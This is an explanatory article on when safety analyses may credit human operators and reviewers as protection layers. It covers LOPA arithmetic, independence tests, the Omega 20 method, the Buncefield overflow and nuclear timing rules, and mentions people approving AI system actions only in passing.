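# When safety analyses may count on people: crediting human operators and reviewers as safety barriers

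## What it means to count a person as a safety barrier

In safety engineering, a person can count as a safety barrier in the same sense as a valve or a shutdown system. In a typical case, petrol flows from a pipeline into a storage tank at a fuel depot. When the level rises too far, an alarm sounds in the control room, and an operator has to close a valve before the tank overflows. An engineer calculating the risk of an overflow must decide whether to count on the operator to close the valve, and how reliable to assume the operator is. If the engineer assumes that the operator usually succeeds, the calculated risk falls and the depot may need less automatic protection. Analysts face the same decision with nuclear plants, aircraft, vehicles, and AI systems whose output or actions a person checks.

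Process safety, the branch of engineering that deals with fires, explosions and toxic releases at industrial plants, has explicit rules and terms for deciding when a safety analysis may count on people. An *initiating event* is the failure or error that starts an accident sequence, such as a level gauge sticking or someone sending fuel to the wrong tank. The US-based Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) counts operational errors as initiating events, along with mechanical failures and external causes. A *safety barrier* is anything, technical or human, that can stop an initiating event from becoming an accident. Many engineers call it a protection layer, and CCPS mentions human action in its definition of that term.

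The *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that a barrier does not work when it is needed. CCPS distinguishes it from a frequency by tying it to the moment of demand. Bridges (2010) explains in *LOPA and Human Reliability* that a PFD of 0.1 for a person means responding correctly at least nine times out of ten. The *risk reduction factor* is 1 divided by the PFD, so a PFD of 0.1 gives a factor of 10 and a PFD of 0.01 gives a factor of 100. *Credit* is the reduction in calculated risk that an analyst claims for a barrier. An analyst who gives an operator no credit sets the operator's PFD to 1, so the calculated risk is the same as it would be without the operator.

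### How the credit enters the sum

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a method that multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the PFDs of the barriers against it. Take some invented numbers for the depot. An overfill starts 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator who answers the alarm has a PFD of 0.1. Above the alarm level sits an automatic trip, a device that closes the valve without anyone's help, with a PFD of 0.01. The sum is then:

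0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents per year

With credit for the operator, the estimate is one accident in 10,000 years. Without it, the estimate is 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 accidents per year, or one in 1,000 years. Both calculations are for the same depot and differ only in what they assume about the operator.

The factor of ten matters because analysts compare the result with a target. If the company tolerates 0.0001 accidents a year, the depot passes with the credit and fails without it. Without the credit, the company has to reduce the risk tenfold some other way, perhaps by buying a trip with a PFD of 0.001. The conference paper *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* (2013) states that the more credit an analyst takes for the alarm, the less reliable the automatic system behind it has to be.

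Real analyses have more terms. After an explosion at the Buncefield depot north of London in 2005, British regulators, industry and trade unions drew up guidance on the use of LOPA for overflowing tanks. HSE's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, contains a formula that in simplified notation reads:

$$f = \sum_i f_i \times E_i \times \mathrm{PFD}_{i1} \times \mathrm{PFD}_{i2} \times \dots \times M_i$$

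Here $f_i$ is the frequency of initiating event $i$. $E_i$ is the chance that the necessary conditions hold at the time (a tank can overflow only while someone is filling it). $M_i$ is the chance that an overflow then does the harm, which depends partly on whether the vapour ignites and whether anyone is nearby. Each PFD has the index $i$ because a barrier may work against one cause of an overflow but not another.

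Multiplying the PFDs is legitimate only if the barriers fail independently. Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi (2020) show in *Cyber LOPA* where this condition enters the calculation. If λ is the expected number of initiating events per year and p is the probability that all the barriers fail together, the expected number of accidents per year is λp, whatever the statistical distribution of the initiating events. Independence is needed only when the analyst then replaces p with the product of the separate PFDs. In the depot example, that product is 0.001. But if the operator fails whenever the trip fails, because both depend on the same broken sensor, p is 0.01 and the accident frequency goes back up to 0.001 a year, the same as with the trip alone.

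In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), analysts give credit only to an *independent protection layer*. P2SAC, a process safety centre at Purdue University, defines this as a barrier that neither the initiating event nor the action of any other layer can impair. A human barrier must pass this test and several others before an analyst may give it any numerical credit.

### Detecting, diagnosing and acting

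*Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (Miché and Périnet, 2009), a method from the French industrial-risk institute INERIS, divides every human barrier, such as an operator's response to an alarm, into detection, diagnosis and action. Each part can go wrong. In one of the method's examples, a worker checks a pipe for leaks by coating it with a foaming product and blowing air through it (detection), reads bubbles on the surface as a leak (diagnosis) and closes the pipe (action). The action includes only what blocks the accident. If an inspector finds that corrosion has thinned a pipe, the safety action is to stop the installation or bypass that stretch of pipe. Replacing the pipe is a repair and does not count, because it comes too late to block the accident.

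HSE requires every protection layer, human or technical, to have the same three elements. A high-level alarm on its own is therefore not a barrier, even if it has its own sensor, because it cannot stop the flow of petrol. The barrier consists of the alarm, the operator, the display and controls, any communication between operators that the response requires, and the valve or pump that stops the transfer.

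The barrier fails if any link fails, so small weaknesses add up. Suppose an operator misses 4% of alarms, misreads the situation in 4% of the remaining cases, and closes the wrong valve or acts too late in 3% of the rest. The chance that all three steps go right is 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.97, or about 0.894, so the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.106. Equipment failures add to this. In the example calculations of *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, the hardware alone contributes a PFD of 0.045 with ordinary control equipment and 0.024 with safety-rated equipment. With either kind of equipment, an alarm barrier could not reach a PFD of 0.01 even if the operator never made a mistake.

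In the Buncefield accident, the chain failed at its first step because no alarm reached the operators. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the account by the two agencies that jointly regulate major hazards in England and Wales, a delivery of unleaded petrol into Tank 912 began on the evening of 10 December 2005. At 03:05 the next morning the level gauge stuck, and the control room screen showed a steady level while the tank kept filling. The three alarms meant for the operators all took their readings from that gauge, so none sounded. A separate high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves and set off a final alarm, but it did not work because the installers had left off a padlock that held its test lever in the working position. They seem to have thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device. Petrol was spilling from the roof vents by 05:37, and the vapour exploded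 just after 06:01. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one.

Nobody in the control room had the chance to diagnose the problem or close a valve in those two and a half hours, because nobody knew there was a problem. A reading that stays flat during a delivery is itself a warning, but the control room staff were used to relying on alarms, so they had no particular reason to study the screen when no alarm had sounded.

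### Three roles

How a person detects a fault depends on the job. Miché and Périnet distinguish passive detection, in which the information comes to the operator and may interrupt other work, from active detection, in which the operator has to look for it. They also distinguish barriers that compensate for a fault while a dangerous process is running from barriers that verify conditions before the process starts. Together, these distinctions give three roles.

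The depot operator's role is *answering an alarm*. The operator has to notice the signal, understand it and respond while the process is already heading for an accident. Between alarms, the operator can do other work.

*Supervising automation and taking over* means watching a machine that does the work and stepping in when it goes wrong, whether or not a warning comes. *Practical human factors*, from the consultancy Risktec, describes a version in which the operator monitors changes in the system's state and confirms that automatic systems have started when they should. A driver supervising an automated car has the same role. The person must often find the fault unprompted and be ready to do the machine's normal work by hand.

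*Reviewing* means checking an output or a proposed action before it takes effect, with the power to reject it. At a fuel depot, a second worker may check the valve settings before a transfer begins. A person who approves an AI system's command before the system carries it out is also a reviewer. No physical process is escalating during the check, and Miché and Périnet's only timing requirement for barriers of this kind is that the check actually happens before the operation. The difficulty for the reviewer is finding a fault in something that another person or a machine has presented as correct.

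Ordinary work does not qualify for credit in any of these roles. An operator who loads a reactor with the right chemical is running the plant, and Miché and Périnet do not count this as a barrier. They also do not count the operator's ability to notice a slip while making it, since that is part of doing the task.

### When the person is the initiating event

An operator can start an overflow as well as stop one. HSE lists possible human causes, including overestimating the space left in a tank, sending fuel to the wrong tank, miscalculating the filling time and failing to stop the transfer. The analyst calculates the frequency of such an event by multiplying the number of times someone does the task each year by the probability of an error each time. If a depot fills a tank 25 times a year and the operator forgets to stop one fill in 500, he or she starts an overfill 0.05 times a year.

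This can greatly increase the LOPA estimate. Suppose the invented total is still 0.1 initiating events a year, but half come from a faulty gauge and half from the operator's own failure to stop the transfer. When the gauge is at fault, the analyst may still credit the operator with answering an alarm that uses a different sensor, so this half contributes 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.00005 accidents a year. In the other half, the operator would have to catch their own lapse. HSE warns that an analyst may have to rule out the credit in that situation, and without it this half contributes 0.05 × 1 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The total is 0.00055 accidents a year, five and a half times the original answer, and the operator's own errors account for about nine tenths of it.

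### Why analysts want the credit and regulators limit it

The most obvious reason to credit operators as a safety barrier is cost, since they are already on the payroll and automatic protection costs money to design and install. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimated that automating some of the safety actions that operators performed at 143 reactors would cost $72 million, mostly for equipment and installation (*Item B-17*). To compare costs with benefits, the staff assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 during the stressful first response and once in 1,000 later on. They thought that a more careful analysis could shift the balance of cost and benefit by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements because it judged that better training,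 simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. Its staff also argued that compulsory automation would not be cost effective, and reviewers supported this position, according to NRC records from that year.

An operator can also check an alarm against a second reading and let a delivery continue if the alarm is false, whereas a simple trip stops the delivery whenever its sensor reads high. This is useful to the business, but it is a weak argument for a low probability of failure on demand (PFD), because an operator who is used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real one.

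People's ability to handle the unforeseen is a better argument for keeping them in the system. Miché and Périnet observe that working situations vary too much to predict them all, and that people constantly adapt the rules to circumstances, sometimes for the better and sometimes not. Yet their method leaves out people's capacity to anticipate hazards and to recover from their own errors, because its simple model of detection, diagnosis and action cannot represent that capacity. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) has the same limitation. The probability of failure on demand that an analyst claims for an operator covers one expected response to one foreseen cause, so it mostly leaves out the ability to improvise that makes operators valuable.

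Regulators worry about crediting operators in place of equipment. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) warned that more nuclear plants were replacing automatic actions with operator actions, often without enough thought about human performance. At one of them, Prairie Island in Minnesota, the owner found in 1995 that an emergency water intake could not deliver the flow that the safety analysis required. The revised analysis relied on operators to shut off nonessential users of cooling water after an earthquake. It also assumed that a canal not built to withstand earthquakes would stay usable for at least an hour, which would give the operators time to act. The NRC objected that operators might omit a step or take a wrong one and so cause accidents that nobody had analysed, and it took enforcement action.

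British regulators have similar concerns. HSL (2015), the laboratory of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises inspectors to look especially hard at any decision to give an operator a function that demands high reliability or repeatability. HSE's *Preventing the propagation of error and misplaced reliance on faulty systems* (2001) adds that linked human errors can defeat several supposedly independent defences at once, which makes the LOPA multiplication invalid. Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield* reports that the investigation board wanted independent, automatic overfill prevention so that depots would not depend on someone responding to an alarm. HSE made fully automatic protection the benchmark for large petrol tanks but still allowed credit for an operator's response under suitable conditions.

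Industry practice remains divided on how much credit to give an operator's response. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* states that this response should never be the last defence against serious harm. It describes some analysts who give the response no credit and others who claim it reduces risk by a factor of more than 10. Bridges reports that some companies refuse to give credit partly because they find it hard to estimate how often their own operators make mistakes, and even harder to measure it.

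## Independence, capability and the size of the credit

In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), an operator's response to an alarm earns credit only if it passes five tests. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) set out the tests in books from 2001 and 2015, and *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) explains how they apply to people. The response must be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, and it must be capable of stopping the accident. The company must also maintain it, validate it with evidence that operators succeed as often as the analysis assumes, and audit that evidence, typically after one year and then every five years.

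IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry, has similar rules. Its independence clause requires analysts to show that failures common to several layers are rare enough for the plant to get the protection it needs. HSE condenses the tests into three (effective, independent and auditable) and applies them to every layer in the calculation. An annex to IEC 61511 applies them only to layers labelled "independent", which could tempt an analyst to credit a weaker response by labelling it something else.

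A response counts as capable only if it can end the danger without help from any other layer. Bridges and colleagues ask whether the response suits the plant's current mode of operation, such as start-up, and whether the operator is strong enough to turn the valve and can act fast enough. Miché and Périnet also ask whether the accident could stop the operator from acting, for instance by endangering anyone who approaches the controls.

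A written procedure or a training course fails this test because it cannot detect a rising level or close a valve. Analysts sometimes claim credit for them anyway. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 studies of fuel tanks that companies had sent to the British regulator, seven of them in detail. One company had multiplied its calculated risk by 0.2 for staff training and by 0.5 for its fire alarm and emergency procedures, a tenfold reduction in total. The review advised removing both factors.

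Training and procedures matter for validation but are not enough. Some companies believe that having both entitles them to claim a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. Bridges and colleagues reply that nobody would accept this reasoning for equipment, and that a company needs data on its operators too, for instance from timed drills. HSE similarly wants companies to develop a test of the people that resembles the functional test of a valve or sensor.

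### The operator who made the mistake

If an operator's error started the accident sequence, the analyst may not take credit for the same operator correcting it. Bridges and colleagues justify this rule on the grounds that many causes of error persist. An operator who was tired, ill, drunk, overworked or following faulty instructions when the error happened probably still is when the alarm sounds. A mistaken belief can also persist, and an operator who thinks that petrol is flowing into Tank 1 has a reason to dismiss a high-level alarm on Tank 2 as false.

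HSE describes the rule as the simplest and most conservative approach, because it ignores recovery even where the analyst can identify a good way to recover. As an alternative, HSE allows a specialist in human reliability to estimate the chance that the operator will notice and correct the error. The specialist must consider the type of error, the information that would reveal it, how well the warning helps with diagnosis, and the time left. This alternative makes most sense for memory lapses, because an operator who has forgotten about a transfer needs only a reminder, which an alarm with its own sensor provides. It makes much less sense for errors caused by a wrong belief or exhaustion, so an analyst who cannot tell which kind of error will occur has good reason to use the simple rule.

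The French method, Miché and Périnet's Omega 20, is more lenient towards people who check their own work. It accepts such a check as independent if the operator makes it during a different piece of work. In their example, an operator in a paint workshop cleans a mixing reactor, closes the valve at the bottom, and must confirm that it is closed before pouring in the next batch. The check counts if the operator makes it after connecting the pipes for the next batch or inspecting its raw materials, but not at the end of the cleaning.

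HSE would treat either check as part of the operator's ordinary reliability and give it no separate credit unless a specialist assessment supported doing so. This position is easier to defend, because an interval may expose a brief lapse of attention but does not help with fatigue or a mistaken belief about which valve belongs to which reactor. Miché and Périnet themselves mention that the operator in the paint workshop could confuse the valve with another reactor's.

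### When a second person checks

If someone else does the check, the operator's fatigue no longer affects it, but the two people may still fail together. According to HSE, checking often reduces risk less than companies expect. Operators may be reluctant to check a colleague's work, or may assume that an experienced colleague has done the job properly.

Much depends on the error that the check is supposed to catch. Suppose a worker has to open a valve by hand and a second worker has to check it:

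- The first worker may forget the valve altogether. If the check starts only when the first worker reports that the job is done, it never takes place.
- The first worker may open the wrong valve. If he or she then shows the checker which valve to look at, or if both use the same faulty drawing, the checker will confirm the mistake.
- The first worker may open the right valve only partly. The checker will find this only by seeing something that the first worker could not see or did not look at.

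A check can make the original work worse, because people who know that someone will check may take less care. HSE therefore asks analysts to explain in writing why the checker would succeed where the first person failed. It grades the dependence between the two people from complete to low, and allows no credit when the analyst is in doubt. It also excludes informal checks, such as a field operator's habit of glancing at the tank levels, because nobody is obliged to make them and they may lapse without anyone noticing.

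### Shared sensors, controllers and valves

In a simple LOPA, HSE requires every element of an alarm layer, including the sensor, the operator and the valve or pump, to be separate from the failure that started the sequence and from every other layer. If the tank gauge has failed, alarms that rely on its readings get no credit, as was the case for all three of the operators' alarms at Buncefield. If the sequence began with a valve that would not close, the analyst cannot credit an operator with closing that valve.

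Companies have broken this rule even in studies that looked cautious. In one study reviewed by Chambers and colleagues, the company assumed that the automatic tank gauge would fail 0.5 times a year and credited operators with answering the gauge's own alarms, at a PFD of 0.3. The reviewers found 0.3 reasonable for an operator with no other tasks at the time. But a failed gauge gives no alarm for operators to answer, so the PFD for these failures should have been 1. The study therefore understated their risk by a factor of more than three.

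Credit is harder to judge when an alarm shares a controller with other functions. Most plants run on a *basic process control system*, the computers that keep levels, flows and temperatures where they should be, and these computers usually display the alarms as well. The strict approach gives no credit to an alarm that depends on this system if a fault in the system started the sequence, or if the analyst has already credited the system as another layer. HSE permits a less strict approach if the alarm has its own sensor, input electronics and means of stopping the flow, so that it shares only the central processor with the other function, because sensors and valves usually fail more often than processors. Even then, the control system may count as a layer at most twice, or once if its own failure is the initiating event. Some companies have a policy of never crediting more than one function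 of the same processor.

Giving two alarms separate electronics does not help if the same person has to answer both. At 11 of the 15 sites in the review by Chambers and colleagues, protection against overfilling consisted of a high-level alarm and a second, higher alarm, each of which needed an operator to respond. An analyst who assigns each response a PFD of 0.1 gets 0.01 for the pair. But if one operator has to answer both alarms, and most failures happen because that operator is absent or overloaded, the true figure stays close to 0.1. Miché and Périnet credit only the weaker of two barriers that do the same job and share an operator or a valve. As an exception, they allow credit for both barriers when the same operator checks conditions before a process starts and responds to trouble once it is running, as long as the barriers have nothing else in common.

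Software that warns of a stuck gauge or an unexpected movement of fuel fails the test for the same reason. It typically alerts the operator who already has to stop the transfer, so HSE treats it as an aid to that operator rather than another layer of protection. HSE also warns analysts to watch for operators who have come to rely on the software to tell them when to act.

### Omega 20 step by step

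The tests above determine whether a person may count as a safety barrier. Omega 20 also offers a way to work out how much credit the person deserves. Miché and Périnet wrote it for risk engineers who are not specialists in human behaviour. A working group that includes the operators visits the site and compares the written procedure with how people actually do the task, taking detection, diagnosis and action in turn.

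A human barrier gets credit only if it meets three criteria. It must be independent of the cause of the accident. It must work in the conditions of the accident, which means that the operator has the necessary knowledge, tools and protection. And the operator must be able to finish in time.

A barrier that meets these conditions starts at confidence level 2. Level 2 reduces the calculated risk by a factor of 100, level 1 by a factor of 10, and level 0 not at all. The starting level assumes that a person in good conditions fails about once in 100 attempts. The group may raise this estimated failure rate but never lower it. For each part of the task, the group examines whether the working situation meets two requirements. If it meets both, the barrier loses no levels. If it meets one only partly, the barrier loses one level, and if it fails to meet one, the barrier loses two.

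| Part of the task | What the group asks | A reason to deduct one level | A reason to deduct two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, when a signal comes to the operator | Is the signal clear? Is the operator there and free to respond? | The signal appears among a limited number of others | The operator is seldom where the signal appears |
| Detection, when the operator has to look | Is the information easy to get? Does the operator have time for the check and treat it as a priority? | Getting the information takes some effort | The operator's schedule leaves no proper time for the check |
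| Diagnosis | Is it plain what is wrong? Is there enough guidance on what to do? | The operator has to convert units or do a calculation | The rule is so general that the operator nearly always has to adapt it |
| Action | Is the stress acceptable? Is the action simple? | The steps have a strict order, but the operator can go back | The operator cannot reverse the effects of a wrong step |

The final level is 2 minus all the deductions, with a minimum of 0. If the barrier involves several people, the group must confirm that each person knows their role, that their messages are unambiguous and that their means of communication work. Otherwise the level is 0. In one example, an operator measures the acidity of a mixture and must not heat the reactor if the result is outside the safe range. If the measurement falls at the end of a shift, the next operator could start the reaction without knowing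 the result. The plant prevents this by overlapping the shifts so that the first operator can pass the result on.

Another example shows the whole calculation. A workshop has four chemical reactors in which a reaction can run away, meaning it heats up faster and faster until it is out of control. The operator has ten minutes to stop it by opening a valve on the floor above, which floods the reactor with water.

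In the first version of the example there is no alarm, and the operator must watch a temperature curve and flood the reactor when the temperature rises by 1 °C per minute. The working group deducts one level for detection, because the operator may have walked away for a moment and several reactors may be in a risky phase at once. It deducts two for diagnosis, because the operator has to work out the rate of heating from a curve whose scale may be as coarse as 5 °C per division. It deducts two more for action, because the response takes about six of the ten minutes even on optimistic assumptions. The deductions total five, so the barrier ends at level 0. The training was another reason to refuse credit, because the trainers told the operators during exercises that the reaction was running away, so nobody had ever practised recognising it.

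In the second version, a safety controller calculates the rate of heating. It sounds an alarm throughout the workshop and shows on a screen which reactor has crossed which limit. Detection and diagnosis now lose nothing. An operator who has stepped away needs about two minutes to get back and another three to reach the valve past drums and bags of raw material. The group deducts one level for the stress of having only ten minutes for this. The result is:

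2 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 1

Level 1 allows a factor of 10. The operator, valve and ten-minute limit have not changed, so the improvement comes entirely from the alarm and from exercises that now begin with it.

This level covers only the human part. For the complete barrier, Miché and Périnet take the lowest level among the operator, the sensors, the controller, the alarm and the valve. This rule is convenient, but it can overstate the barrier's reliability. At level 1, the operator and the equipment may each fail almost once in ten demands. The barrier works only if both work, so in the worst case its probability of failure is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, which is too high for level 1. HSE avoids the problem by applying its limit to the combined PFD of people and hardware.

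### A factor of 10 or a factor of 100

The credit that companies give alarms ranges from none to a factor of 100, according to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), an American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) meeting talk based on a survey of over 200 safety practitioners worldwide. At the hypothetical fuel depot, a factor of 100 would change the estimate from one accident in 1,000 years to one in 100,000 years.

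Published limits also differ, partly because they apply to different kinds of alarm and different tasks. HSE, following IEC 61511, allows a PFD no lower than 0.1 for an ordinary alarm. To claim a lower PFD, a company must design the alarm as a safety system under the full standard and have a specialist assess how reliably the operator observes, diagnoses, plans and acts. *Designing issues of the alarm system in context of functional safety* (Kosmowski, 2015) lists the requirements for a PFD between 0.1 and 0.01. The alarm must normally be independent of the control system and have the highest priority on the operator's display. The operator needs training for the specific failure, a clear written procedure, and a response that is simple, obvious and always the same. Kosmowski advises against claiming a PFD below 0.01 for any operator action, even a simple one with several alarms.

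According to Miché and Périnet, France's environment ministry normally allows at most level 1 for the operator who runs the process and level 2 for a third party who repeats a check. Omega 20 allows level 2 without a third party, and level 3 when a second check follows the first before a process starts, for example when a laboratory repeats the operator's acidity measurement. The second check adds only one level because colleagues who trust each other may informally agree on who really does the checking.

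| Source of the limit | Largest factor | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| LOPA practice, according to Bridges and colleagues | 10 | The response passes the five tests |
| HSE | 10 | Ordinary alarm |
| Kosmowski | 100 | Safety-rated alarm and a simple, rehearsed response |
| French ministry | 10, or 100 for a third party's repeat check | No special justification |
| Omega 20 | 100, or 1,000 with a second check before start-up | No deductions |

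Companies that refuse all credit often say that people make mistakes. Bridges and colleagues call this a prejudice, because instruments fail too and people can recognise false alarms. They report drills at three companies in which operators responded correctly every time, although the drills did not test whether they would have noticed the alarm. Bridges and both colleagues work for Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that sells this kind of validation, so they have a commercial interest in the question.

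A better argument for refusing credit is that companies often cannot show they have earned it. Chambers and colleagues found that analysts usually took a PFD of 0.1 for the operator straight from the standard, without evidence from the site, and that many studies failed to show that their layers were independent. A company that cannot properly justify the figure and show independence is safer with no credit. But for a response that passes the five tests, a PFD of 1 is too pessimistic an estimate, because it assumes that the operator never succeeds.

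The argument for a factor of 100 is that trained people rarely fail at simple tasks when they have clear information and enough time. An annex to IEC 61511, quoted by Miché and Périnet, offers some support, putting the failure probability of a trained person who is not under stress between 0.01 and 0.0001. But it gives 0.1 for an operator's response to an alarm and 0.5 to 1 for a person under stress. The favourable figure therefore fits an unhurried check before start-up much better than an emergency.

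Equipment also limits the credit for alarms. With the safety-rated alarm hardware mentioned earlier, an operator who fails once in 100 alarms gives a total PFD of about 0.034, or a risk reduction factor of roughly 30. Even the consultants who favour human layers do not ask for that much credit. Bridges and colleagues estimate that, with excellent control of working conditions, people fail to diagnose and answer a critical alarm about one time in ten, or slightly less often.

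Omega 20's own examples seldom reach level 2 either. Both of its checks before start-up end at level 1. The operator in the paint workshop has to climb stairs for a repetitive check about 1,000 times a year, and the one who measures acidity looks after several reactors. The only example that reaches level 2 concerns a watchman who passes a fuel store every 90 minutes and must put out any fire before a firewall gives way after two hours. The group first deducted one level because his other duties might delay a round, and two for stress, because a fire could burn for about 95 minutes before he had the extinguishing system running. The company then added a compulsory checkpoint and cut his other duties, and the group raised the barrier from level 0 to level 2. Those changes address only the first deduction. The fire can still burn for about 95 of the 120 minutes, so by the method's arithmetic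 the watchman should have stayed at level 0.

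## How much time a person must have

An operator earns credit only by finishing in time, whether the limit is the watchman's two hours or the ten minutes at the runaway reactor. Every method for checking this compares two times. The time available depends on the plant, and engineers calculate it by modelling how the fault develops. The time needed depends on people, and analysts estimate it by splitting the task into steps, watching operators do it or running it on a simulator. The person may count only if:

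time available > time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act + margin

The margin covers errors in the estimates. At the invented fuel depot, suppose the alarm sounds when the petrol is 60 cm below the roof vents and the level is rising by 2 cm a minute. The tank will overflow in 30 minutes. The valve takes 4 minutes to close, so the operator has to start closing it within 26. If it takes 1 minute to notice the alarm, 8 to check a second gauge and 3 to reach the controls, the operator needs 12 minutes, which leaves a margin of 14.

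Nuclear regulators and process companies both use this comparison, but they disagree about when to start counting the time, how long to allow for diagnosis and how large the margin should be.

### The nuclear 30-minute rule

Nuclear regulators are more cautious. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says safety systems should start automatically after any fast-acting fault, typically one that needs a response in less than 30 minutes. The plant should then stay safe for about 30 minutes without human action, so a cooling system, for example, needs enough water to last that long. WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators, has a similar rule for existing reactors. It accepts earlier operator actions only if the plant justifies them, has clear procedures for them and regularly practises them on a full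 simulator.

The rule restricts what a safety analysis may assume, but operators can still act sooner. They may start a safety system before the automatic signal does, or try to restore one that has failed. But during the 30 minutes they should not be able to switch off or turn down a system that is responding correctly to a signal.

The rule applies to *design basis* accidents, the faults that a plant's design must be able to handle. Analysts study these using deliberately pessimistic assumptions. When they estimate the overall probability of an accident, they use realistic timings instead, and some methods calculate the operators' chance of failure from the time available. ONR also exempts actions that limit the damage in severe accidents, but it wants inspectors to treat claims about quick action in such accidents with considerable caution, because operators know these events only from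 exercises and limited simulator models.

ONR's 30-minute rule rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they may be under stress and facing many alarms before they fully understand what is happening. With more time to think, they are less likely to make the wrong decision. ONR admits that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would give a different answer for each event and each plant.

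This argument supports a waiting period, but it would equally support 20 or 45 minutes instead of 30. A fixed number is useful because a designer has to choose the size of a water tank long before there are any operators to time, and the rule keeps the designer from assuming they will be fast. ONR treats the 30 minutes as an early design assumption, which the plant's owner must test as the design matures.

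### The timeline from T0 to T4

ONR divides the response into stages, using seven points in time:

| Point | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T0 | The plant needs the safety system |
| T1 | An alarm or other indication tells the operators so |
| Tp | The operators have diagnosed the problem and are ready to act |
| T2 | The analysis may start to count on their action |
| Tc | The operators have finished the action |
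| T3 | Last moment at which the safety system can start and still make the plant safe |
| T4 | The plant is in a safe, stable state |

T2, the earliest time at which the analysis credits operator action, is either 30 minutes after the alarm at T1 or the time the operators are ready (Tp), whichever is later. A crew that is ready after 8 minutes therefore gets no credit for acting before minute 30, and a crew that needs 40 minutes gets credit only from minute 40. The analyst adds the time the action takes to T2 to get Tc, the time the action is complete. The response passes if Tc comes before T3. The operators cannot use the time between T3 and T4, because the equipment needs it to bring the plant to a safe state.

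The timeline has two margins, one between Tp and T2 and the other between Tc and T3. The first shows how much caution the 30-minute rule adds. If the operators need 28 minutes to get ready, the rule leaves them only 2 minutes in reserve, and inspectors have to judge whether that covers the uncertainty in the estimate. The 28 minutes should already include time for the operators to finish what they were doing and orient themselves. ONR also recommends checking whether a foreseeable delay could suddenly turn a success into a failure.

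The 30 minutes apply only once. If new information arrives later in the accident, the analyst must show there is enough time to deal with it, but need not allow another half hour.

### When the clock starts

WENRA counts the 30 minutes from the initiating event, whereas ONR counts them from when the operators learn that the plant needs the safety system. Suppose a pipe breaks and the alarm sounds ten minutes later. WENRA's period ends 30 minutes after the break, when the operators have known for only 20 minutes. ONR's period ends 40 minutes after the break. For many events the difference is small, because the alarm follows almost at once.

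ONR's starting point makes more sense if the purpose is to give people time to think, since nobody can diagnose a fault before knowing that something is wrong. But an analyst who uses it must also account for the delay before the alarm. At Buncefield, T1 never occurred because no alarm reached the operators. ONR requires the plant's safety case, the written argument that the plant is safe, to state how long the system takes to detect the fault and alert the operators.

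### Distant valves and crane drivers

Operators often have to leave the control room to open a valve or switch off a pump by hand. A safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which ONR quotes, suggests that an analysis count on actions in the control room only after at least 30 minutes, and on actions out in the plant only after at least 60 minutes. Both figures are examples, and the IAEA wants each plant to justify its own.

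ONR has no 60-minute rule and warns that an hour may not be enough. When the control room directs the action, the analyst must allow 30 minutes for detection and diagnosis, then add the time for passing on instructions, travelling and doing the job. If those three steps take 5, 15 and 20 minutes, the operator finishes 70 minutes after the alarm.

Less time can be acceptable when there is little to diagnose. ONR gives the example of a crane driver who has to respond to an alarm or keep control of a load. The driver is already at the controls, only a few things can go wrong, and all of them are obvious. The right response is always to stop the crane. The main reason for allowing 30 minutes, that people need time to make sense of a confusing situation, hardly applies here. It would be harder to justify a shorter time for someone who has to take back control of an automated car, because they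 were not driving when the trouble began.

The crane is one of several exceptions. Owners of simpler nuclear facilities may argue that the rule has little value for them, and workers at a nuclear chemical plant may need to evacuate well within half an hour. Owners of an existing plant that relies on early human action to start or support a safety system must explain why automating that action is not reasonably practicable. For new plants, ONR strongly expects designers to follow the rule as far as they reasonably can.

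### A standard that varies the time with the event

The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 takes a different approach. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from 1991, describes the 1984 edition as a set of simple timing tests for use early in design. They helped engineers decide whether operators could start a safety system or whether it had to start automatically. In the 1994 edition, the times depended on how often an event was likely to happen at a reactor. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, give these figures, in which n is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch:

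| Expected frequency of the event | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total if n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Between once in 10 and once in 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

The figures are based on simulator measurements and are meant to cover 95% of responses. Even the longest total time for a single manipulation is under 30 minutes.

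Lee and colleagues, who work for the Korean engineering company KEPCO E&C, use the standard to argue that 30 minutes is often too pessimistic. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries water away from the reactor's cooling circuit. Safety analyses for several Korean plants assume that operators do nothing for 30 minutes after the break. For the American design on which these plants are based, the NRC allowed credit for operator action after 10 minutes. A longer assumed delay makes the calculated consequences worse, so the Korean plants appear to have less safety margin. They concede that someone would still have to check whether the American times suit Korean plants.

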